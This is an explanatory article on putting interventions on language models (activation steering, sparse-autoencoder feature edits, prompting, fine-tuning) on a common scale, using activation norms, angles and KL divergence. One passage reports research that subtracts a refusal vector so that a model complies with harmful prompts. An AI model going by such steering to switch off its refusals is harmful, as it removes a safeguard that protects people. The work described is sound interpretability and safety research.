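# Measuring the Strength of Interventions on Language Models So That Methods Can Be Compared

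## What an intervention is and why its size is hard to compare

An intervention on a language model is a change that a researcher makes to the model's internal activations, prompt or weights to study the effect on its output. Some researchers intervene to control a model, for example to make it refuse dangerous requests. Others want to find out what a part of the model does. For example, if a direction in the model's activations represents cheerfulness, pushing the activations along that direction should make the text more cheerful. Many methods exist for both purposes, and most have a strength setting, but these settings have no common unit. Two methods can look very different only because a researcher applied one more strongly, so a fair comparison needs some measure of how large a change each method makes.

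### From a prompt to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. These probabilities add up to one and are together called the next-token distribution. To produce text, a program draws a token from the distribution, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again.

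*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard picture of what happens in between. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, first turns each token into a vector, called its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token's position to another, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Each part adds its output to the vector it receives. The running total, which is the embedding plus everything the layers have added so far, is called the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

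This additive design makes the residual stream a convenient place to intervene, because whatever a researcher adds at one layer stays in the sum and reaches all later layers unless one of them cancels it. It is also the most common place to intervene in steering work, as Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau note in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026).

After the last layer the model rescales the final vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The product is one score per token, the logit. A function with the name softmax then turns the logits $y$ into probabilities:

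$$p_i = \frac{e^{y_i}}{\sum_j e^{y_j}}$$

Only the differences between logits determine the output probabilities. With a vocabulary of two tokens, equal logits give probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and raising one logit by 1.386 gives 0.8 and 0.2. Every intervention, wherever it enters the model, can change the output distribution only by changing these differences. The model computes the clean distribution without the intervention and the intervened distribution with it.

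### The interventions

Activation steering adds a vector to the model's activations while the model runs. The best-known recipe is contrastive activation addition, or CAA, from *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). The researcher collects paired examples that do and do not show a behaviour, runs them all through the model, and records the activations $h$ at one layer. The steering vector $v$ is the mean over the examples with the behaviour minus the mean over those without it. On a new prompt the researcher then replaces

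$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

where the number $\alpha$ is the steering coefficient. At zero nothing changes, and a negative coefficient pushes away from the behaviour. An earlier method, Activation Addition, from *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), takes the difference from a single pair of prompts, such as one about love and one about hate. CAA averages over hundreds of pairs to get rid of the noise in any one of them.

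Even within this recipe, the coefficient $\alpha$ alone does not determine the size of the intervention. Taimeskhanov and colleagues add the vector $v$ at every position of the prompt, whereas other researchers add it only at the last token, so the same $\alpha$ and $v$ produce interventions of quite different sizes.

Sparse autoencoders allow finer-grained interventions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate small network trained on a model's activations. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the original vector from the list. Each entry in the list is an SAE feature with its own direction in the model's activations. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) worked with an SAE of 131,000 features for the model Gemma 2 9B, and fewer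 than 60 features were active at a time in their SAEs. One of the features made the model output words about reputation.

A researcher can amplify a feature, clamp it to a chosen value whatever the prompt, or ablate it by setting it to zero. Ablation has no strength setting. Its size depends on how active the feature was, so it does nothing on a prompt where the feature was already zero. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* that clamping to one constant value may have drastically different effects on different tokens and prompts. They therefore set the edited feature to $\alpha$ times the largest feature value present at that point.

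Prompting and fine-tuning are the older ways to change what a model does, and a survey by Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, treats them as the alternatives to work on activations. A prompt has no coefficient that sets its strength. One can write "be cheerful" or "be extremely cheerful", but nobody knows how far apart the two are in strength. Fine-tuning trains the weights further on new examples, so its strength depends on things like the number of training steps and the learning rate, and the change applies to every later prompt. Both belong in the comparison because they are strong competitors. In *RealControlBench*, a benchmark by Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), prompting had higher instruction-following and follow-up success than every steering method on all three models tested.

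### Equal settings, unequal pushes

Papers on steering often write $\alpha$ for the strength of every method, even though the settings have little in common. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) uses it for three methods. In CAA, $\alpha$ multiplies a difference between activations. In K-Steer, which trains a classifier to recognise behaviours from activations, $\alpha$ multiplies a gradient of the classifier's loss. In COAST, $\alpha$ is a blending weight between the original activation (at 0) and the activation transformed by a matrix fitted to successful and failed runs (at 1). Other methods have no multiplier. ODESteer, a baseline in *UniSteer* (2026), moves the activation in many small steps, and its setting is the number of steps. Angular Steering rotates activations, so its setting is an angle. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) varies that angle from 0 to 180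 degrees and varies the coefficient of additive steering from −10 to 10.

We can't meaningfully say whether five steps are more than a coefficient of 5, or more than 30 degrees. Bhalla and colleagues say that their own $\alpha$ must be tuned for each method and model, and "cannot be used to compare the effects of interventions across methods".

Interventions are hard to compare even when both methods are of the same kind. Suppose two researchers each build a CAA vector for cheerfulness from their own examples. Vector A has length 2 and vector B has length 8. Both researchers use coefficient 5, so A moves the residual stream by 10 units and B moves it by 40, while the residual-stream vector itself has length 100. With A the model writes the same text as before, and with B it writes something noticeably more cheerful. This doesn't show that B steers better, because B was also applied at four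 times the size.

The experiment doesn't show which set of examples captured cheerfulness better. A and B might point in the same direction, in which case A with coefficient 20 and B with coefficient 5 are the same intervention, and the researchers have learned only that B is longer. A might even point in the better direction and, at coefficient 20, produce more cheerful text with fewer mistakes than B. The length of a CAA vector is only the distance between two averages, and it may be large because the examples behind those averages also differed in topic or style.

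Comparing steering vectors at the same coefficient is a more serious mistake than it looks. Taimeskhanov and colleagues analysed a simplified language model that has learned its training data perfectly and proved that, for small coefficients, the rise in prediction error on ordinary text grows with the square of $\alpha$. If A and B are parallel, B therefore raises the error about sixteen times as much as A at the same coefficient. They also proved that, as $\alpha$ rises, the probability of most tokens climbs to a peak and then falls, and that the position of the peak depends on the prompt. A comparison at one coefficient may therefore test one vector before its peak and another well past it. The proofs rely on strong simplifications, such as assuming that each context contains tokens of only one concept, but experiments on eleven real models showed the same peaks, and error that rose as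 $\alpha$ moved away from zero in either direction.

Differences between models are larger still. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how much activations vary among texts with the same label, such as positive reviews. The average variance per dimension was about 0.01 in LLaMA-3.1-8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B. The typical spread, which is the square root of the variance, is therefore several hundred times as wide in Gemma. A push large enough to overwhelm LLaMA's activations could be negligible in Gemma.

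### KL divergence

Since the settings are so hard to compare, it is tempting to ignore them and look at the model's output instead. The usual tool is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same tokens,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The logarithm compares the two probabilities of a token $x$, and the sum averages this comparison over all tokens, weighted by $P$. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

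Take the two-token vocabulary again. The clean distribution gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.5 each, and an intervention moves them to 0.8 and 0.2. Then

$$\mathrm{KL} = 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.8} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.2} = -0.235 + 0.458 = 0.223 \text{ nats}$$

"Yes" has become more probable and contributes a negative term, while "No" has lost more than half of its probability and contributes a larger positive term. The sum is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It has no general upper limit. The calculation is the same for a real vocabulary of many thousands of tokens.

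The order of the two distributions matters. With the intervened distribution in first place, the example gives

$$0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} = 0.193 \text{ nats}$$

The clean-first KL is 0.223 and the intervened-first KL is 0.193, so a KL value is incomplete without its order. The gap is small here, but it can become very large when an intervention nearly rules out tokens to which the clean model gave high probability. Other divergences would give different numbers again.

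The two-token calculation does not use a coefficient, an angle or a layer, so the unit applies to a steering vector, a clamped feature, a rewritten prompt or a fine-tuned model. The researcher only needs to be able to read the probabilities before and after the intervention.

### Four measures of size and what they are for

KL divergence on the output is only one of the options, and researchers have taken four routes.

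- Measure the push inside the model. Bhalla and colleagues use the normalised difference between the activation vector before and after the edit.
- Measure the shift in the output. Paulo and colleagues define the strength of an intervention as the average clean-first KL that it causes over a set of prompts.
- Measure the disturbance on unrelated text. Sadeghi and Becker average the same KL over neutral sentences and compare steering directions only where this side effect is equal.
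- Compare whole curves. The researcher varies each method's setting and plots the wanted effect against its cost, for example in coherence, with no need to pick a single strength.

Which of them is appropriate depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone choosing a method for a product wants a ranking, and cares about what the method breaks as well as what it achieves. The order of such a ranking can depend on the score used. On the model Qwen3-8B, Cai and colleagues found one steering method slightly ahead of prompting when the model had to decide whether to call a tool, ask for clarification or decline (42.00% against 40.50%), but well behind on the follow-up score (16.25% against 24.50%).

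To interpret features, Paulo and colleagues have one language model describe what a feature does to another model's output, and then score how well the description fits the changed text. They require interventions to be equally strong because a strong enough one can force a fixed output, which is trivial to describe.

A researcher may also want evidence that an effect comes from the intended concept and that an arbitrary push of the same size would not produce it. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models toward "unknown" on factual questions and looked at uncertain errors, which are wrong answers that a model seldom repeated when sampled again. Steering raised abstentions on these questions by 44 percentage points in LLaMA, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. A random direction with the same KL on neutral text raised them by 7, 9 and 1. Matching the KL matters a good deal for that conclusion, because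 a harder push in the random direction also moved uncertain answers far more than confident ones.

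## Measuring the push inside the model

The most direct way to put two interventions on one scale is to measure how far each moves the activation vector. Let $h$ be the activation before the edit and $h'$ the activation after it. We can compute the size of the push without the model's output, as the length of $h'-h$, the angle between $h$ and $h'$, or the position of $h'$ along the direction of the concept.

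The main advantage of measuring the push inside the model is that the measure doesn't depend on the outputs. For additive steering, a researcher can calculate the size of the push before the model generates any text, needing only a few runs to find out how long typical activations are. A measure taken on the output requires a set of prompts, and its value depends on which prompts are used. Fixing the push in advance, say at 30% of the activation's length, also prevents researchers from testing ten strengths and reporting the one at which their own method leads. This protection disappears if they try a range of pushes and keep the best, which is common. It is also easy to make a null direction of equal strength as a control, by scaling a random vector to the same length.

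### Coefficients and lengths

The raw coefficient is the poorest unit, because the push in $h' = h + \alpha v$ has length $|\alpha|\,\|v\|$. The remedy is to divide the vector by its own length:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\hat v, \qquad \hat v = \frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

The push now has length $|\alpha|$, so the cheerfulness vectors of lengths 2 and 8 from the earlier example would both move the residual stream by 5 units at coefficient 5.

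The correction matters most when a study compares sources of steering vectors. Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026), in *Genesis Steering*, compared seven safety datasets to find which gives the best vector for switching refusal on and off. For each dataset, they built a vector at layer 16 from 128 refusals and 128 compliant answers, then scaled it to length one so that no vector would look more efficient just because it was longer. They tried every whole-number dose within a fixed range, subtracting the vector on harmful prompts and adding it on harmless ones. A prompt counted as flipped if any dose switched the response between refusal and compliance without garbling the text.

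On the model Tülu-3-8B, the vector from the dataset WildGuardMix flipped 99% of prompts, averaged over both directions, and the one from Do-Not-Answer flipped 73%. Vector length can't explain that gap. But a prompt counts as flipped if any dose in the range flips it, so the percentages don't compare the vectors at equal strength. Bodin and colleagues also recorded the lowest dose that flipped each prompt, which comes closer to comparing strength. Similarly, in their theory, one direction is more effective than another if a shorter displacement along it moves the activation across the boundary between refusing and complying.

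### Length as a share of the activation

Activations also differ in scale between models, as the comparison of LLaMA and Gemma showed, and between the layers of one model. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, therefore make the push proportional to the activation it acts on:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\hat v$$

Here $\alpha = 0.3$ means that the added vector is 30% as long as the activation, at any layer of any model. Activation norms (lengths) also vary within a single layer. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) reports the norm at the last token of many prompts. Its standard deviation was 8% of the mean in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 53% in Gemma-2-9B-it, so in Gemma even a well-chosen constant would give a push several times as large, relative to the activation,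 on some prompts as on others.

Xenos and colleagues swept $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 for four additive methods that shared the same code and differed only in the vector. Their own method, one of the four, removes from the vector whatever the target concept shares with other concepts. It beat the plain difference of means by 0.36 to 0.47 points on AxBench, which scores from 0 to 2 how well a model works in a concept while still answering fluently and relevantly. They kept the best-scoring strength for each method, so the size of the push may have differed between methods even though all four used the same scale for $\alpha$.

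Their other baselines don't add a vector. Two blend the original activation with a transformed version, and Angular Steering rotates it. The paper acknowledges that these methods have "no directly comparable knob", but researchers can still compare the size of the resulting changes by running each edit and recording $\|h'-h\|/\|h\|$ afterwards. This is close to the normalised difference that Bhalla and colleagues use. However, researchers can't know the strength in advance, because it depends on the original activation.

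One experiment added a single SAE feature at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where activations have a norm of roughly 15, to make the model mention the Eiffel Tower. Weak pushes didn't change the answers. The tower began to appear when the push reached about half the typical norm, and slightly stronger pushes produced strings like "E E E E". No coefficient in this narrow range worked for every prompt. For the question "Who are you?", 8 was enough and 11 produced gibberish, but a request for business ideas needed 11 before the tower clearly came up. The half-norm threshold comes from one feature in one model and may not hold elsewhere. The dependence on the prompt is more worrying, because it means that pushes of the same size can have very different effects.

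An experiment in *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to show what happens when researchers ignore the norm. The researchers looked for the smallest coefficient at which an SAE feature raises the model's refusal rate by ten percentage points, and tried the same values, up to 20, at every layer. In Gemma-2-2B this worked at layer 22, but at layer 24 the output degenerated so widely that they left the layer out of their main analysis. They attribute this to the norm, which was about 188 at layer 24 and about 75 at layer 22, so the same coefficients applied roughly 2.5 times as much force.

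They did not test this explanation, and it conflicts with their formula, $h + \alpha v$. The force can be 2.5 times greater only if the code multiplies the coefficient by the activation norm, which the formula does not do. If the code does this, the push was the same share of the activation at both layers, yet the text collapsed at one of them. If it does not, the push was a smaller share at layer 24, so the larger norm can't explain the collapse. The case is a warning against reusing one set of coefficients across layers, but it does not support the idea that pushes of the same relative length have the same effect at different layers. Layer 24 is 92% of the way through the model, and a push there may work differently from one at an earlier layer.

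### Angles and concept scores

Rotation methods turn the activation toward the concept and keep its length. For them the natural unit is the angle, or the cosine of the angle between the activation and the concept direction. With $s$ as a concept direction of length one, Aparin and Gaintseva call this cosine the concept score:

$$c = \frac{\langle h, s\rangle}{\|h\|}$$

The score is 1 if the activation points exactly along the concept and 0 if it is at right angles to it. Scoring direction alone is reasonable because simple classifiers trained to read a concept off the activations did almost as well when every activation was scaled to length one. On movie-review sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, accuracy was 92.5% with the length and 92.4% without it. A classifier given only the length got 53.4%, little better than guessing.

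Relative length and angle are easy to convert if the starting point is known. For an activation that starts at right angles to the concept, adding a vector along $s$ has these effects:

| Push as a share of the norm | Rotation | Concept score reached | New norm, as a multiple of the old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.7° | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 26.6° | 0.45 | 1.12 |
| 1.0 | 45.0° | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 2.0 | 63.4° | 0.89 | 2.24 |

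Doubling the push does not double the angle, and no push along $s$ can turn this activation by more than 90 degrees. The rows would be different for an activation that already points partly toward the concept, so matching on the angle of rotation differs from matching on the score reached.

*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* compares methods at the same score, which is the cosine between the steered activation and the target direction. It also requires the activation's length to stay the same. Many activations meet both requirements. If the target direction is the north pole of a globe, the required cosine fixes the latitude and leaves the longitude open. Slerp, the standard formula for rotating one vector toward another, goes straight north to that latitude. The paper's own method chooses the point on that latitude that disturbs other features the least. Both methods reach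 the same cosine, so any difference in damage comes from the choice of longitude. Angular Steering is harder to compare this way because it rotates within one fixed plane and can't always reach the required latitude.

A matched comparison on the concept score can also include additive steering. Aparin and Gaintseva compute a separate coefficient for each token, so that every token arrives at the same target score $\gamma$ from wherever it started:

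$$\alpha = \|h\|\left(\frac{\gamma\sqrt{1-c^2}}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}} - c\right)$$

They then compared this matched addition with a rotation to the same score. The two resulting activations point in exactly the same direction and differ only in length, because the rotation restores the original norm. Addition makes an activation 1.4 times as long when it raises the score from 0 to 0.7.

Across seven models and four datasets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity, the two methods did about equally well at low scores. At high scores, addition did less damage to the model than the method that leaves the norm unchanged. It usually had much lower perplexity, meaning that the model still predicted ordinary text better, and higher accuracy on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, while the effect on the target behaviour was comparable on average.

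This result means that neither angle nor length ranks the two methods correctly by harm. In the example above, both methods turn the activation by the same angle, and rotation does more harm even though it moves the activation a shorter distance (0.76 times its norm, compared with 0.98 times for addition).

The gap may matter less in practice. Aparin and Gaintseva also held the score fixed and varied only the norm of the rotated activation. At a score of 0.7, increasing the norm by 20% cut perplexity from 152 to 84 times its normal level, but the model is useless at either level. At 0.3, the same change cut perplexity from 1.71 to 1.69 times normal. At that score, steering had already improved the target behaviour by about 6 percentage points, compared with a peak of about 7. Matching on the concept score alone therefore looks reasonable within the usable range, at least at the single layer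 they tested in each model.

Matching only the average score is riskier, because with one global setting for all tokens, some overshoot the target and others fall short. At high scores, turning every token by a fixed angle raised perplexity far more than adding a fixed vector and restoring the length, even though both methods preserved the norm and reached the same average.

### Position along the concept direction

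The distance between examples with and without a behaviour can also serve as a unit of strength. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) train a classifier to separate, for example, honest from dishonest answers by their activations, and take its weight vector, scaled to length one, as the direction $\hat v$. Projecting an activation onto $\hat v$ gives its position $\rho$ on a line, where dishonest answers cluster around a mean $\mu^-$ and honest ones around $\mu^+$. They scale the steering vector so that a coefficient of 1 moves an activation by exactly $\mu^+ - \mu^-$, the distance between the two means. Unlike a length, this unit relates the push to differences that occur in the model's own activations.

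One can also fix the destination and let the push vary. Their target method leaves a token alone if it lies on the honest side of the classifier's boundary, and otherwise moves it to

$$\mu^+ + \alpha\,\sigma^+$$

where $\sigma^+$ is the standard deviation of the honest group. At $\alpha = 0$ this is still a considerable intervention, since every token on the dishonest side lands on the honest mean. Their mirror method reflects tokens across the boundary, and there $\alpha = 1$ is a full reflection. Suppose the means are at 0 and 4, the boundary is at 2 and $\sigma^+$ is 1. With $\alpha = 1$, a token at 0.5 moves to 4.5 under uniform steering, to 5 under the target method and to 3.5 under the mirror method. A token at 3 moves to 7 under uniform steering and stays where it is under the other two.

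When a system prompt told Llama-3.3-70B to deceive, all three methods raised its honesty to between about 62 and 77 out of 100 at their best layers, with similar coherence. Uniform steering reduced the model's general ability the most. Herbster and colleagues chose the setting for each method that gave the best result while keeping at least 90% of normal coherence, but they didn't equalise the total push. Part of the other two methods' advantage may therefore come from pushing fewer tokens, and a fair measure of strength would have to include both the number of tokens pushed and how far each one moves.

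### The objection that equal pushes have unequal effects

All of these units describe how an intervention changes the activation, but people usually compare interventions by their effect on the text. Vectors of the same length, applied at the same layer, can affect the text differently.

One reason is that a vector's length doesn't show what the vector contains. Xenos and colleagues deliberately built a vector from examples of which about 90% shared a topic. Its cosine with the topic direction was 0.849, so about 72% of its squared length lay along that direction, and a push of 30% of the norm with this vector is mostly a push toward the topic. Its AxBench score fell from 0.565 to 0.306.

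Cleanly separated directions also differ in how large a push they need. Khan and colleagues tested 100 SAE features at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. Some produced the ten-point rise in refusals at a coefficient of 2, others only at 10, and 12 did not produce it at any coefficient up to 20. SAE directions normally have length one, so these are real differences in effect per unit of push, but the exact values are uncertain because the keyword test detected only 57.5% of refusals.

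The cleanest evidence comes from a side experiment in which Aparin and Gaintseva tilted a steered activation slightly toward some other direction, without changing its norm or its concept score. For a given tilt, the distance from the original activation is also the same in every direction. Tilting toward directions in which activations vary a lot raised perplexity by 32 to 43%, while tilting toward random directions raised it by 15 to 21%. These averages rest on very few cases, but the edits had different effects even though they are equal by every measure in this section.

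Defenders of activation-space measures can accept all of this and reply that the fault lies with ordinary distance. *Minimizing Collateral Damage* replaces it with a weighted one. With the activations scaled to length one, the cost of an edit is

$$(h'-h)^{\top}\,\Sigma\,(h'-h)$$

where $\Sigma$ is the average of $h h^{\top}$ over a body of reference text. The matrix makes movement expensive along directions that activations use heavily. If the weights for two such directions are 9 and 1, a push along the first costs as much as a push three times as long along the second. This agrees with the tilting experiment, and it keeps the original advantage, since the researcher can compute the cost without looking at any output. On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the cost tracked the loss of accuracy on six benchmarks closely, with correlations stronger than −0.9. That alone doesn't prove that the weighting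 helps. Any measure that grows with the strength of steering will correlate with an accuracy that falls with it, and plain length might have done nearly as well. The matrix also describes where activations usually lie, which is not quite the same as how strongly the later layers respond to a change.

Khan and colleagues found that features with many close neighbours in the SAE tended to need smaller coefficients. This is probably because a push along one feature also activates its neighbours. The rank correlation reached −0.546 in Gemma-2-9B. But the geometry predicted only the order of the features by coefficient size, and almost nothing about how large a coefficient each one needed.

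Matching the size of the push is useful when a researcher wants to know whether the effects differ. To test whether a model responds more to a refusal direction than to a random one, the researcher has to make the two pushes equal and let the effects vary. Setting the strengths to make the effects equal would hide the difference the researcher is looking for. For that kind of question, at one layer of one model, relative length or a matched concept score is a sensible measure. Both are much less useful for comparing a steering vector with a rewritten prompt or a fine-tuned model, because rewriting a prompt or fine-tuning a model changes the activations at many layers at once, which leaves no single push to measure.

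## Measuring the shift in the output by KL divergence

Rewriting a prompt or fine-tuning a model doesn't apply a single push that we could measure. But like every other intervention, it changes the next-token distribution, so the output seems like the natural place to measure the intervention's size.

Suppose we want to compare a cheerfulness vector with the instruction "be cheerful". We run the model on fifty questions with and without the instruction and measure an average KL divergence of, say, 0.5 nats. We then raise the vector's coefficient until it also causes an average of 0.5 nats on the same questions, and compare the texts. If someone doubles the vector's length, we reach 0.5 nats at half the coefficient, so the intervention is the same.

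A clean-first KL also translates fairly concretely into token probabilities. At 0.5 nats, a token the clean model produces is typically $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$ times as probable without the intervention as with it. At 2 nats the factor is 7.4. A push of 30% of the activation's norm doesn't translate into the model's output in a comparable way.

### Intervention scoring

Paulo and colleagues arrived at this measure while trying to explain SAE features automatically. In their main pipeline, a language model called the explainer receives passages that activate a feature and generates a short description of it. A second model, the scorer, then uses the description to predict which passages activate the feature.

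The method works badly for features that mainly affect what the model writes next. The reputation feature in Gemma 2 9B is active where a word about reputation is likely to follow, and these places share no simple property. The scorer's score for identifying which passages activate this feature was only 0.6, compared with about 0.5 for guessing.

Paulo and colleagues call a feature like this an output feature and argue that it is better described by its effects. The explainer then only has to identify a simple pattern in the output. Describing the inputs would require it to approximate everything the model computes before the feature becomes active, which may be very hard if the model is capable. Anyone who wants to steer the model also needs a description of effects, and earlier research on neurons found that descriptions that score well on activating text often predict the effects of an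 intervention poorly.

Their intervention score measures how much more probable the scorer finds an explanation after reading intervened text than after reading clean text:

$$S = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{i}\big[\ln p_M(z \mid i)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{g}\big[\ln p_M(z \mid g)\big]\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $i$ is a continuation the model writes with the intervention, $g$ is one it writes without the intervention, $z$ is the explanation and $p_M$ is the scorer's probability. Suppose the explanation is "fruits and vegetables". If the scorer gives it a probability of 0.0002 after a clean passage and 0.004 after an intervened one, a twentyfold increase, the pair contributes $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$ to the average. In practice the researchers sample one clean and one intervened continuation for each prompt.

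Subtracting the clean term removes the advantage of vague explanations. The explanation "common English words" fits nearly any passage, so it is about as probable after clean text as after intervened text and scores close to zero. Long explanations may still have an advantage, because the log probability of a phrase is a sum over its tokens and each extra token can add to the score. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that their scores do not account for length.

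### Why strong interventions are easy to explain

Making an intervention stronger can raise the intervention score. The Eiffel Tower feature from the previous section made Llama write "E E E E" when the intervention was slightly too strong. The explanation "the letter E" would score very well on that text, even though the feature is about the Eiffel Tower. Paulo and colleagues note more generally that "sufficiently strong interventions can be trivially interpretable", because they make the model produce a fixed output distribution.

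This can happen with additive steering because, as $\alpha$ grows in $h + \alpha v$, the added vector becomes much larger than the original activation. Later layers rescale their input, so they receive almost the same vector whatever the prompt was. The output distribution then hardly depends on the prompt, and a few tokens sampled from it are easy to describe.

This would ruin most comparisons. Suppose researchers push one feature so hard that the model writes "the the the" after every prompt, and push another just enough to make the prose slightly more formal. The first feature gets the higher score, but the researchers could have got a similar score from the second by turning up its coefficient. A team could likewise make its whole SAE look more interpretable than a rival's by intervening more strongly.

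The remedy that Paulo and colleagues propose is to compare scores only between interventions of equal strength. They define the strength of an intervention $I$ over a set of prompts $\pi$ as

$$\sigma(I;\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_I(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $p$ is the clean distribution and $p_I$ the intervened one. This is the KL strength. In words they describe it as the divergence of the intervened distribution "with reference to" the clean output, which could be taken either way, but in the formula the clean distribution comes first.

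This definition averages over prompts, so two interventions with the same strength can change the output by different amounts on individual prompts. For example, an intervention that causes a KL of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.1 nats on three prompts has a strength of 0.5 nats, and so does one that causes 0.5 nats on all three. The first barely changes the output on one prompt and changes it a great deal on another.

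Matching interventions by KL divergence removes the advantage a method would get from simply being applied more strongly. The matched interventions may still force an output, depending on how high the common KL level is and how the change is spread over prompts.

### Setting every feature to the same strength

For each feature, Paulo and colleagues took 40 passages of 64 tokens in which the feature was active from RedPajama-v2, a large collection of web text. To cover weak as well as strong activations, they sorted the candidate passages by the feature's highest activation in each and took eight from each fifth. They then turned each passage into a prompt by cutting it off at the first token that activated the feature. They left out features that were active on fewer than 200 of 10 million tokens.

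The researchers gave ten of the 40 prompts to the explainer, Llama 3.1 8B. For each prompt, it receives a list of the tokens that the intervention made more probable, with the size of each increase, but no generated text. In one of the worked examples that the researchers give it, the intervention raises the probability of "4" by 0.11 after "Given 4x is less than 10," and of "one" by 0.14 after "For some reason", and the right answer is "numbers".

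The other 30 prompts are for scoring. The model continues each prompt by at most eight tokens, once normally and once with a fixed amount of the feature added at the last prompt token and every token after it. The scorer is the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, whose probabilities are better calibrated because it has not been trained as a chat assistant. The researchers give it the passage followed by the words "The above passage contains an amplified amount of", and record the probability it assigns to the explanation as the next words.

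The coefficient that produces a given KL differs from feature to feature, so the researchers find it by binary search. Suppose the target is 0.5 nats. A coefficient of 40 turns out to cause 1.2 nats on the scoring prompts, which is too much, so they try 20 and get 0.3. The answer should lie between the two. They try 30 and get 0.68, then 25 and get 0.47. That is within 10% of the target, so the search stops. (These numbers are only an illustration, but the 10% tolerance is theirs.)

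Binary search relies on the KL rising with the coefficient. Paulo and colleagues found that it sometimes doesn't, and then the final KL can miss the target by more than 10%, so they report the average KL they observed. These exceptions are not very surprising, given that Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that a token's probability can rise to a peak and then fall as the coefficient grows. But they are a small problem for matching strength by KL. If the KL rises, dips and rises again, two or three different coefficients can give the same KL, and the texts they produce may not be equally easy to explain.

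Two further details limit what "equal strength" means in this experiment. The formula covers only the first token after the prompt, but the intervention continues throughout the eight-token passage that is scored. Each feature also has its own prompts, chosen from passages where it is active, so a strength of 0.5 nats for a cooking feature and the same strength for a law feature are averages over quite different passages.

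The researchers also ablated features. Because an SAE never reconstructs an activation perfectly, they added the reconstruction error back after setting the feature to zero, so that the edit removed only the feature. To compare other methods with an ablation at matched KL, researchers would have to tune those methods to the KL the ablation causes, as with the instruction "be cheerful".

### Results on Gemma 2 9B

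Paulo and colleagues used two controls to check whether high scores were meaningful. The first was a random SAE with 131,072 random unit-length directions in activation space, about 50 of them active at a time, as in the trained SAE. This control tested whether any direction has a describable effect when pushed hard enough. For the second, they shuffled the explanations among features of the same layer at the same KL. If the shuffled explanations had scored well, the scorer would have been responding to something common to all intervened text.

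At layer 32, about three quarters of the way through the model, trained features scored higher than random ones, and the advantage was larger at higher KL. Real explanations also scored higher than shuffled ones. Intervening more strongly was not enough to raise the score, since random features caused the same KL as trained ones but remained uninterpretable even in late layers.

This control calls for slight caution because it matches the shift in the output but not the length of the push. If later layers respond weakly to a random direction, the binary search will reach the target KL only at a very large coefficient, and the model may malfunction under a push that large. Some of the difference between trained and random features could then reflect garbled text. I expect this to matter most at high KL, where the difference was largest. It would be easy to check by reporting the length of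 each push next to its KL.

Scores also rose toward the later layers, probably because those layers are closer to the output. Layers would be hard to compare by coefficient or even relative length, because activation norms differ so much between them. KL strength makes the comparison straightforward, because every layer's features cause the same average shift in the output distribution. The kind of shift still differs. The low scores in early layers suggest that a push there spreads its effect over tokens with no obvious theme, though a low score can also mean that the explainer missed a pattern. Llama 3.1 8B is a fairly weak explainer. When Paulo and colleagues tested it on ordinary explanations of activating text, its median score was 0.70, compared with 0.76 for the 70B version.

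The researchers had expected some features with poor ordinary explanations to have clear effects. To check this, they compared the intervention scores with fuzzing scores. In fuzzing, the scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. At layer 32 the correlation between the two scores was slightly negative, so features with low fuzzing scores had, on average, somewhat more explainable effects. The two scores had little correlation in early layers, because all intervention scores there were low. They also had little correlation at layer 41, the last layer, and the researchers don't know why.

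A slight correlation at one layer is weak evidence for a general trade-off between the two kinds of interpretability. But their hypothesis requires only a good number of features that score low on fuzzing and high on intervention, and they found many at layer 32.

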